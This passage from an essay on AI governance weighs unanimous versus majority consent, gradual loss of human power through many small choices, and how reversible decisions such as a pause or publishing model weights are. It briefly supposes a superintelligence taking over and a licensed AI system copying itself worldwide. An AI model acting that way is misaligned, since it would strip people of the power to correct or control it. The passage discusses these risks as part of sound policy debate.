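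Unanimous consent therefore can't settle the dispute, because requiring it would let one person block a cure for the whole world, or one company block any restriction on what it launches. Haggstrom's proposal to require a solid majority of the world's population is more workable, but it would still leave many people with a future they had voted against.

There may also be no single moment at which to ask for consent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading* (2024) compares the spread of AI to water freezing outward from separate points. It warns that many local changes could draw civilization towards a post-human state "that no one individually intended", much as farming displaced hunting and gathering. *Alignment and succession* adds that people could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. For example, families might sell their farms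 to automated companies at a good price, and towns might let AI systems run their schools because exam results improved. Everyone could agree to each of these steps without agreeing to the eventual loss of power.

### Which choices can people take back?

A pause is easier to reverse than a takeover by a superintelligence, but it isn't fully reversible. At present rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, and nothing could bring back those whom AI might have saved. Still, the survivors could end the pause whenever they decided it had been a mistake. After extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, and after a permanent transfer of power to machines, people could correct it only if the machines allowed it.

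A pause can also become hard to end, because the officials who enforce it may want to keep their powers and researchers may lose the skills needed to restart. More's requirement that regulators set a time to review each restriction addresses this well. A review date on a licence gives less protection, because the licensed system might have copied itself around the world by then.

Most decisions about AI are less extreme. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program next month if its doctors have kept their skills. A country that lets AI systems run its courts could take them back, but doing so would get harder every year as fewer people remembered how to judge a case. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies that others have made.

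It seems reasonable to leave the burden of proof on regulators when people can easily undo a choice, and to move it to developers as the choice becomes harder to undo. More could accept much of this, since he gives priority to irreversible harms in his list. An old man who would have taken the risk still has a serious complaint about the delay, especially if he won't live to vote on it again. But people who lose a vote on a pause can usually try to end it at the next one, a chance that people who lose a vote on an irreversible launch may never get.
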